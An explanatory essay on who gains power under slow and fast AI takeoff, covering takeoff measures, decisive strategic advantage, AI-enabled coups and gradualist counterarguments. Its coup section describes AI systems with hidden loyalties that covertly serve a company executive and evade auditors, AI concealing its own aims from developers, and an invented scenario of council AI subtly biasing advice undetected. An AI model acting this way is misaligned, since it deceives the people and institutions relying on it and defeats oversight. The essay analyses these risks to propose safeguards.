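# Who Gains Power Under Slow and Fast AI Takeoff

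## What slow and fast takeoff mean and what counts as power

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It begins around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work. Some researchers expect a takeoff to last years or decades, others months or less. Companies, governments, workers and voters need time to notice and respond to changes, so the length of a takeoff may affect who holds power at the end.

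The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI can do AI research. If AI systems help design better systems, which then do the same work faster, progress could accelerate sharply. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s.

### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff by the clock. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The clock starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops when it is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists two milestones in between. At "crossover", the system itself supplies most of the work that goes into its further improvement. Later, a single system becomes as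 capable as all of human civilisation. Bostrom expresses the speed at any moment as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the higher it is, the less a given amount of effort achieves. After crossover, optimisation power rises because each gain in intelligence adds to the effort available for the next one. If recalcitrance rises just as quickly, the rate of improvement stays the same.

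In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to measure takeoff speed by economic growth. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research group, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. For example, if output grows by 12%, 16%, 20% and 30% in four successive years, it roughly doubles, and if it doubles again in the next year, the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3% a year until the year in which it doubles, the takeoff is fast.

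Even the slow case is much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and that works out to a little over 2% a year.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), one of the most detailed models of takeoff, uses another measure. It measures the time from when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them, and gives even odds that this takes less than three years. The blog essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

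These measures can give different results for the same events. Suppose a takeoff lasts two years in an economy that had been growing at 3% a year, and output doubles in the second year. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's timescale but fast by Christiano's test, because no four-year doubling of output came before the one-year doubling. For the same reason, anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and expects it to double output annually once it exists, will probably predict a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, however smoothly the technology improves.

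Writers have given the most labels to a takeoff that lasts several months. Bostrom would have called it moderate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review largely drafted by language models and directed and checked by RAND researchers, calls a takeoff over weeks or months "rapid", a category it says covers both "fast" and "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls a takeoff over "months or years" slow and reserves "fast" for one over hours or days.

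A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. This division is useful for questions about power because legislatures, courts and electorates seldom finish anything important in a few months, so a fast takeoff is too short for most institutions to respond. In a slow takeoff, the economic effects are large and visible before the most powerful systems exist.

### Arrival, growth, diffusion and the number of leaders

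The speed of a takeoff is separate from its date. AGI could arrive next year and take twenty years to become superintelligent, or arrive in 2060 and become superintelligent in a month. Sarma and colleagues point out that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AGI comes very early, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Speed also differs from continuity, which CeSIA treats as a measure of surprise. By that measure, progress can be very fast and still follow a curve that observers could have extrapolated, or be slow on average but come in unexpected jumps.

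People also confuse the growth of capabilities with their diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to users and rivals. Sarma and colleagues describe three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, widely used products and workflows incorporate it. Later still, it has measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or relations between states. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after initial adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around one.

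Researchers' own forecasts show the same gap. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review discusses, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of labour at 2116. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, so the dates are of little use now. The 69-year gap between them is more informative, although part of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

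Capabilities can grow and diffuse at different speeds, and the consequences for power depend on which is faster. If capabilities grow quickly and diffuse slowly, a developer could hold systems far more capable than anything on sale while offices, shops and economic statistics look ordinary. Outsiders might learn about these systems only when the developer chose to use them. If capabilities grow gradually and diffuse quickly, the economy could change drastically without a sudden advance in any laboratory, and most of the change would take place in public. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two speeds will stay close together, while those who expect a rapid one think they could diverge.

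Diffusion to users also differs from diffusion to rivals. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can reach millions of customers without handing over the model itself. Competitors catch up only if they copy it, steal it or discover the same methods independently. Forethought notes that buyers can train their own models on the outputs they pay for, so the sales do help competitors somewhat.

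Takeoffs also differ in the number of actors at the frontier, which CeSIA calls polarity. In a unipolar takeoff, one organisation or system pulls far ahead of all the others, and in a multipolar one, several advance with comparable capabilities. CeSIA expects faster takeoffs to tend to produce a single leader and slower ones to tend to produce many. Because this is a disputed prediction, it should not be part of the definitions. A fast takeoff could involve five companies with comparable capabilities, and a slow one could in principle involve only one state.

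### Power as a share of control

Power here means control over economic output, armed force and political decisions. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI after interviews with senior national security leaders, similarly divide state power into the use of force and deterrence, the resources behind national power, and the ability to understand and adapt to a changing environment. That last ability depends heavily on speed, and a government that cannot keep up with events may lose control of them even if it has a large army.

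AI takeoff would start from a world in which power is unequal but far from unified. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and over two billion live in electoral democracies. It also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

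Concentration of power is a rise in the share of control that a few people hold, especially where it is hard to reverse. According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about the profile, some people worry mainly about one person or a small group ending up in charge, while others would also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some imagine a company chief or a head of state deliberately seizing control. Others think economic forces could empower a few people who never set out to rule.

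On any of these readings, power depends on a group's share of control, which can fall even as its income rises. If the world produces 100 units of output a year, one country might produce 20 and everyone else 80. If the world produces 1,000 units after a takeoff, with 900 from that leading country, everyone else's output rises from 80 to 100 while their share falls from 80% to 10%.

| | Before | After |
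|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leading country | 20 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 100 |
| Leader's share | 20% | 90% |

Everyone else is 25% richer, but they have gone from being able to outspend the leader four to one, on weapons or anything else, to being outspent nine to one. Someone who cares only about living standards might welcome this change, despite the reason for alarm it gives anyone concerned with who can overrule whom.

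In this example, the leader's share can grow from 20% to 90% without making the others poorer only if world output rises at least eightfold, which is three doublings. That would take 90 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 30 years, but only three years if output doubled annually. When growth is slow, a country that wants a much larger share usually has to take something from other countries, which are likely to resist. Very fast growth would remove that constraint. Forethought therefore argues that a leading country might come to dominate the world economy without aggression or breaking any international norm, though its analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

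In the extreme case, an actor has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and in other respects that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, so an actor might have such an advantage and never use it. Whether a lead is sufficient also depends on the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. Even an actor with a 90% share of output might lack a decisive strategic advantage, since a country with a small economy and a working nuclear arsenal could still refuse its orders.

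The 2026 essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses a related term for a self-reinforcing lead in income that followers eventually can't reverse to restore the balance. The concept is separate mainly because rivals could build equally good AI models and still fall further behind in how widely they use them and how many computers they own. Power can concentrate without meeting either condition, for instance when a small group takes over one country but not the rest of the world.

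### The actors and the three views

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders count as separate actors because a chief executive's power is different from the company's. Today a chief executive depends on thousands of employees who can object, resign or talk to the press. The chief executive would depend on them less if AI systems did their work.

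Governments command armies and police, collect taxes, and can regulate an AI developer or take it over. Within a government, a head of state may gain power at the expense of the legislature or the courts.

Established firms outside AI have factories, customer relationships and specialised equipment that AI developers lack. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems directing workers in German factories. The German firms might capture most of the gains if several AI companies compete to supply the service, but a single supplier could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains.

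Asset owners hold land, buildings, machines and shares, including shares in the developers. This group overlaps with the others because it includes founders, governments and anyone with a pension.

Workers and citizens, who make up most of humanity, can vote in some countries and earn wages in nearly all of them. Much of their influence comes from powerful people needing them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours observes that a leader who needs a large workforce also has to persuade those workers that the work is at least acceptable.

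Three views differ on how these actors would fare. The first, associated with Bostrom, is that a fast takeoff would let the leading developer turn a modest head start into a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could catch up or intervene. Many gradualists hold instead that progress will be continuous and will spread among many projects through trade and theft, so that close rivals and coalitions can balance the frontrunner. Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrases this position in order to dispute it in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Others, including 80,000 Hours, think gradual progress could also concentrate power, because automation would shift income and bargaining power from workers to the owners of AI and other capital even if no developer ever pulled far ahead of its rivals.

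Bostrom and the gradualists disagree about whether one powerful actor can get far ahead of its peers. Whichever side is right, automation could still widen the gap in power between all these actors and everyone else.

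## The case that a fast takeoff empowers the leading AI developer

Bostrom argues for expecting a single winner by comparing the length of the takeoff with the time gap between the leading AI project and its closest rival. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader completes its takeoff before any rival begins one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated the typical gap between the first and second country to develop a technology, using six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gap was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 months for the fusion bomb, four months each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, one month for human spaceflight, and 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Bostrom doubts that such gaps will ever disappear, because some projects will have better researchers or better luck, and a rival who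 sees that another approach works better may still need many months to switch to it.

Suppose capability grows a thousandfold during the takeoff, at a steady percentage rate, and the follower takes the same path as the leader six months later.

| Length of takeoff | Leader finishes | Follower's position at that moment | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | Month 2 | Four months from starting | At least 1,000 times |
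| One year | Month 12 | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| Ten years | Month 120 | 95% of the way through | About 1.4 times |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but those six months are worth far more when the takeoff is short.

Bostrom expects growth to speed up sharply after crossover, when the system drives most of its own improvement. In his example, a one-year takeoff has nine months before crossover and three after. A leader with a six-month head start becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before the follower reaches crossover. Bostrom thinks that would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap. The gap widens as it does between two cyclists on a steep hill when the first one reaches the top and starts down the other side.

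The argument is strongest for very short takeoffs. Bostrom had in mind hours, days or weeks, which is shorter than almost all of the historical gaps. A six-month takeoff also counts as fast, but it would have lasted longer than three of the six gaps, so a leader in a race that close would need the late acceleration to pull well ahead of its rivals.

Bostrom accepts that followers can also benefit from copying the leader, but only up to a point, since a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods or have the technology to use them. A leader that relies on AI workers would also lose fewer secrets, because rivals could not poach or bribe them as they can human employees. The leader has less of an edge before crossover. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most of a system's improvement in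 that period comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace.

Christiano, who is sceptical of sudden jumps, agreed in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. One reason is that companies start small. If a project with a $1 billion budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce about $10 trillion a year, still a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Frontier developers are now much bigger, and one spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach $10 trillion.

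### Whether rivals would allow it, and whether the leader would use it

Rivals who saw a takeoff coming would have good reason to stop it. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and powerful states to steal foreign projects or destroy them if the host country could not deter an attack. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's.

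A fast takeoff would leave rivals little time to learn of it or organise a response, so they would have to act beforehand, based on a forecast. In 2014 Bostrom saw few signs that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, but the idea that superintelligence could bring decisive power has since become much better known. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race to build AGI. The more governments believe this, the less likely it is that a developer could take off unnoticed, and the more dangerous the months before a takeoff become. A government might also take over the leading company, which would then keep its lead under government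 control.

The leader might also leave its advantage unused, as the United States did when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike to prevent others from getting the bomb. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

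Bostrom gives several reasons why people might hold back in such a position. Conquest takes a lot of resources and its results are uncertain, and most people would not risk everything they have for a chance at more. Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 take power from the other 40, nothing obvious stops 35 of the 60 from then excluding the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 from excluding the last 15. Anyone who can foresee this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

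Better technology would weaken some of these restraints. A country that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would be more tempted to do so than the United States was in 1945. But the fear of fellow conspirators lasts as long as a would-be ruler needs them.

### Who gains inside the leading project

Most people in a company or country that wins a race might gain nothing. Scientists and engineers built the first atomic bombs, but they answered to the military, which answered to the government, which answered to the American electorate. Bostrom notes that this electorate was about a tenth of the world's adult population at the time. With AI, the group in control could be far smaller.

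Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state, and workers to keep the economy going. Since any of these people can refuse, each has a little power over the ruler.

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson explains this dependence with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting each other, so what each one does depends on what they expect the others to do. An unpopular government can survive because everyone expects everyone else to defend it. In mature democracies, soldiers expect their colleagues to uphold the constitution, which helps explain why military coups are so rare in those countries, even though more than 200 coups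 succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. New rulers still need cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed.

Elected leaders can also dismantle the checks on their own power, as happened over many years in Venezuela. Political scientists call this an executive coup. It is slower and usually less violent, but it also depends on supporters, and the leader has to keep persuading them that each step is justified.

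Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Two involve "loyal" AI systems, which serve a particular person even when the law or the institution's purpose requires something else.

The simplest route is to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever runs the institution. Armies would feel pressure to automate because their rivals were automating, and governments might automate to save money. For example, a head of state who is also commander-in-chief could then plausibly argue that military AI should follow their orders, just as weapons have always been under the commander-in-chief's control. Davidson thinks current American law might even permit this, although it would clearly go against the Constitution's aim of dividing control over the military. Better rules are hard to write because they have to specify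 what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war or another emergency, people might deploy the systems before settling that question.

Employees' refusal to help with a coup would matter only until AI systems can do their work. Today they probably would refuse, and Davidson agrees that if a company asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the news would soon get out. Automation would also weaken the public, because a general strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. In a fast takeoff, employees could lose their influence within months.

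A second possibility is that AI systems have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their users while furthering someone else's interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about executives at AI companies, because AI systems that already obey an executive could help build the next generation and pass a hidden loyalty on to products that governments and armies later buy. Auditors might miss it if their tools were much weaker than the company's. But it is far from certain that this would work, because detection methods will also improve, and an executive could never rule out someone discovering the evidence years later.

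The executive also faces the risk that AI systems able to conceal a loyalty from outsiders might conceal aims of their own from the company. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that this should deter anyone sensible from trying. Davidson replied that a company might have better tests than outsiders do and might trust the results, rightly or wrongly. If the company was wrong, the plotters could succeed at first and then lose control to their own systems, which would not return power to anyone else. Fear of misaligned AI therefore restrains only leaders who take the danger seriously.

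The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people could have much better AI than everyone else, including for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the number of frontier developers to fall as costs rise, and they think a government might merge the remaining ones into a single project for security reasons. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. But three close competitors are far from a monopoly, so the argument depends heavily on what happens once AI speeds up AI research.

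Fewer people might also have access to the most capable models. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress became twelve times as fast, a three-month delay would cover as much progress as three years did at the old rate. A company might also restrict its most dangerous systems to a few senior people and replace most of the researchers who would otherwise have used them with AI.

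### How much depends on speed

Exclusive access is the route that depends most on a fast takeoff. When progress is slow, a model that a company has kept to itself for three months is only slightly better than the models everyone else can use. A slow takeoff could still allow a long period of exclusive access, for instance if a government merges all the developers and keeps the results secret for years.

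A leader with openly loyal AI does not need a lead over rivals. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says such loyalty could be enough by itself, since a president who commanded an obedient automated army would not need brilliant strategic advice. But armies and governments must first have deployed AI widely, and they may have more time to do so in a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff matters mainly because legislators and courts would have less time to object, a problem that Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts for human institutions in general.

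Hidden loyalties could arise at either speed, but they would be more dangerous in a fast takeoff because one company might be so far ahead that no outsider could check its work. In a slow takeoff, competitors with similar technology could inspect each other's systems, and auditors would have years to improve their methods.

The most direct result of a fast takeoff is therefore that a few people have extraordinary software but have not yet put it in charge of anything. People disagree about whether that is enough to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of AI workers, if AI systems by then need no more computation than the human brain. They also think one project's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But producing weapons also requires factories. They cite a rough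 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this would fall below $1 only after manufacturers had scaled up production.

Davidson is less confident about this step than the others. In the interview he calls it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access could be enough without loyal AI in existing institutions, because it depends on ambitious claims about what superintelligence could do with little physical infrastructure. A further problem for a company that designed AI for an army is that the army would use hundreds of different systems, and its contractors and security staff would be checking them for interference. Heads of state have an easier task because they already command an army.

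Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". It reflects a rough judgement that some of the necessary steps are less likely than not. The figure is useful mainly as a sign that someone who has studied the danger closely considers it serious but does not expect it to happen.

### How a short-lived lead could become permanent

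A leader who could not win by force might still make a temporary advantage last by changing the rules. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from political institutions, such as a constitution that gives a president a veto. De facto power is what a group can get others to do, whatever its formal position. Groups with more economic resources usually have more de facto power.

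In their theory, political institutions and the distribution of resources determine who has power today. The powerful shape economic rules, which affect who will have resources tomorrow, and try to change political institutions to give themselves more formal power in future. A group whose advantage may soon disappear has a particular reason to change institutions quickly. Institutions sometimes change, but they tend to last, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) observed when explaining why it gave the same three researchers that year's economics prize.

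The theory suggests that a six-month lead in AI could matter for decades. Suppose only one company can defend a country's computer networks against a new kind of attack. The government urgently needs its help, so it offers the company a long contract and a permanent role in deciding which other companies may build powerful AI. Six months later, three competitors can provide the same protection, but the company still has its contract and its role. To remove it, the competitors would have to win a political fight against an opponent with official status.

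AI could also make de facto power last longer without any change in the law. Groups that rule by force have usually had to worry about desertion, rebellion and the death of their leader. Automated forces might remain obedient indefinitely, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

The organisation illustrates the whole process with an invented scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and an intelligence explosion follows. Competitors, including some in China, begin their own within months. The American government, afraid of falling behind, combines all the country's AI development under a council of officials and company leaders. Because Apex was ahead at the crucial moment, it gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems,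 data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. Apex wants to merge with its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power used for AI in the United States. The president proposes blocking the merger. Economic models produced for the council predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. All of the council's AI systems run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, but nobody outside the company has models good enough to detect the bias.

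By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other economies have stagnated. If the United States started with a quarter of world output, it now has half. The executives of Apex and Paradox could seize control of the council openly, but they already get the decisions they want.

Apex's technical lead lasts only months in this story, and most of its power comes from what it obtains during that time. The takeover takes six years and could fail at many points. A court could break up the merger, or an independent laboratory could find the bias in the council's advice. 80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay distributed by default, either because automated research produces only a weak feedback loop or because voters, journalists and existing institutions defend their own influence. The scenario would happen only if all of those groups noticed too late or not at all.

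### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards so that seizing power would again require many people's cooperation. Some are rules about what AI systems may do. Developers would train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build hidden loyalties into AI. Governments would not use AI for partisan purposes, and would divide command of military AI among enough people that no individual could use it to stage a coup.

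Other safeguards would make those rules hard to evade. Independent auditors would check each model for hidden loyalties, with access to its training data, its internal workings and, ideally, the code used to build it. Companies would assign different teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do the work alone. Their security would have to withstand their own senior executives as well as outside hackers.

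The third group of proposals would spread knowledge and access. Developers would tell employees, legislators and auditors what their unreleased systems can do, and would share most capabilities widely. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect important systems, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research. Armies would buy AI from more than one developer. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that two companies could check each other's models, and that one company's system could shut down a robot controlled by the other's.

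Several of these measures have drawbacks. 80,000 Hours points out that government oversight of companies could make it easier for a head of state to stage a coup. Merging all developers into one project might improve security and reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also remove the competitors who could check the project's work. Davidson thinks that a carefully designed single project could be safer than the current situation, and that several well-regulated projects would be safer still. Filan's concern about training AI to obey the law was that the United States exists because people broke the law, and a perfectly obedient army would have stopped them. Davidson agreed that automating an army means deciding in advance which side it will take in a constitutional crisis.

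Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the safeguards would be hard for even a determined leader to remove, because a government cannot rewrite its contracts with developers on its own, and people who had gained influence under the new arrangements would fight to keep it. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so modest obstacles could prevent many attempts. But the obstacles have to be in place before AI can help with a coup, and in a fast takeoff there may be no time to add them afterwards.

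## The case that gradual progress preserves the existing balance

A slow takeoff would give the leader's competitors time to catch up and everyone else time to respond. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that many organisations would therefore probably end up with comparable AI. A company that developed AGI commercially would be likely to license copies for various uses, and its competitors could improve their own systems to match. They thought this would probably preserve "something closer to the existing balance of power" in the short term.

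Cotton-Barratt and Ord claimed only that a slow takeoff would leave the distribution of power closer to today's than a fast one would. Power could still shift a great deal. They were unsure whether having many powerful AI systems would be good overall, but they valued it partly because it would leave more time for safety work and partly because the failure of any one system would matter less.

### Why rivals might stay close

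Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. The weaker system would be almost as useful, so companies and armies would already be using it when the better one appeared. The owner of the better system would therefore face opponents with nearly the same capabilities.

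Gradual progress preserves a balance only if the slightly worse systems belong to somebody else. The second-best model may be the leading developer's own previous one, which doesn't help its competitors. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on Christiano's post, raises the possibility that AGI will be very different from the narrower systems before it. In that case, someone could still make a sudden leap after years of gradual economic change.

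Christiano also argues that hoarding technology is expensive because a developer that sells access can spend the income on more research. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion a year to spend. One sells access to its models, earns $2 for every $1 it spends, and reinvests everything. The other keeps its models secret and raises $10 billion a year from investors. Three years later, the seller can spend $80 billion a year, while the other still has only $10 billion a year. Kokotajlo has replied that investors or a government could support a secretive project for the few years that matter.

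Trade also limits how far ahead a seller can get. Suppose a company produces 1 unit of output, the rest of the world produces 99, and trade between them adds one unit to each side. The company doubles in size while everyone else grows by about 1%. But if the company produces half of the world's output, the same trade makes both sides grow at the same rate. An actor that refuses to trade avoids this limit, but it has to make everything it needs itself, which is usually much slower.

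This calculation depends on the two sides sharing the gains equally, but a company with no real competitors could keep most of them. It could also sell access to its model without giving away the methods behind it.

The argument works better for companies than for states. Once AI dominates the economy, a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would account for a large share of world spending, and Christiano thinks such a project would be a coalition of states rather than an ordinary company. But he accepts that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and he expects this to take less and less time if progress accelerates.

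### Established firms under gradual and abrupt change

Gradual change would suit many established firms because AI would replace some of their assets long before it replaced the rest. AI might soon assess insurance claims as well as an insurer's staff do, for example, but the insurer would still have its policyholders, its licence, its sales agents and decades of private claims records. An AI developer that wanted to sell insurance would need all of these, so it would probably find it easier to sell software to insurers.

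If change were abrupt, the developer might find it worthwhile to enter the industry itself. If AI became able to do nearly all of an insurer's office work within a few months, the developer could staff a whole insurance company with its own AI before existing insurers reorganised. It might also earn more by using its computing power this way than by renting it to them. Some of the insurers' advantages would last longer than others.

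| Asset | If change is gradual | If change is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and distribution | Developers often need the firm to reach buyers | A much better or cheaper product could attract buyers directly |
| Private data and know-how | The firm can use them to adapt AI to its work | They matter less if AI can learn the work without them |
| Licences and regulatory standing | Newcomers wait for approval while the firm adopts AI | They still protect the firm unless governments relax the rules |
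| Factories and equipment | Developers have to buy, build or rent them | They may become more valuable, since software improves faster than anyone can build |

The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has adopted AI without losing its position or its specialists. Ethan Zuckerman reported in *Prospect* in 2025 that it was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also employed 55% more radiologists than it had nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

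Competition between developers may matter as much as the assets of their customers. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur argue that a company that only sells access to AI models is in a weak position. At least three companies offer similar models at similar cost, and customers can easily switch between them. Economic theory predicts that sellers of identical products will undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur found that the companies that built railways, telecom networks and other expensive infrastructure rarely kept much of the value they created. Most of it went to the businesses that used the infrastructure.

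They illustrate the problem with a projection that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion over five years with a 5% profit margin, the industry would need annual revenue of:

$4 trillion ÷ 5 ÷ 0.05 = $16 trillion

For $8 trillion, it would need $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of world output.

Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect developers to move into products and services that customers find harder to leave. The most ambitious are "digital workers", AI agents that join a company's teams and learn how it operates. If the company can't transfer that knowledge to another supplier, it effectively can't replace the agents. Microsoft and other established software firms are competing for the same business, and they have the advantage of existing customers and sales channels. Gradual change gives these firms time to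 adapt, but AI developers can use the same time to make their customers dependent on them.

So far, developers' profit margins have not followed the theory. Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack* (2026) cites estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in about six months. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute this to a temporary shortage of computing capacity. That may be right, but it will be less convincing if margins stay high once capacity is plentiful. They acknowledge that a hard takeoff would make the current economics largely irrelevant, although they consider one highly implausible.

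### How quickly organisations adopt AI

Even a developer far ahead of its rivals would have to get people to use its technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that this will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI's effects to be large but slow.

In Narayanan's slides on the essay, the last stage of adoption is when whole organisations adapt to a new product that early users have already tried. Better AI does little to speed up this adaptation, which may require new laws, new contracts or agreement between people with conflicting interests. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious.

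In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives individuals, organisations and governments many chances to influence the outcome. If they are right, many people will have a say in what AI does. A developer might have an excellent medical model, but hospitals, insurers and regulators would still decide how doctors could use it.

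Narayanan and Kapoor also think common statistics exaggerate the speed of adoption. After its rapid start, ChatGPT apparently took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

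Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but by September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home, whereas new AI capabilities reach everyone at once and people have to keep deciding whether to use them. They think this has probably made adoption only slightly faster. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

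Evidence from 2026 points in both directions. Qiu reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $44 billion by mid-2026. Businesses were paying for AI on a large scale, but Narayanan and Kapur note that some of the surge in demand was wasteful, and that companies were ranking employees by how much AI they used. Economists whose work appeared in the newsletter Import AI in June 2026 estimated that the American "AI economy" was growing by 2,000% a year, yet found this growth "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics".

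A sector that grows 2,000% in a year becomes 21 times as large. If it started at 0.01% of national output and kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 0.2% after one year and more than 4% after two, assuming prices held up and the rest of the economy stayed the same size. So the lack of a visible effect on GDP is weak evidence that such an effect is decades away. But the AI sector's growth also doesn't show much about whether other organisations have changed how they work.

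Narayanan and Kapoor continued to defend their view in a May 2026 essay. It discusses the writer Derek Thompson's observation that GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan still think the need to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators will slow AI's effects on jobs. They also think that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months, which would help prevent any one developer or country from keeping a large lead.

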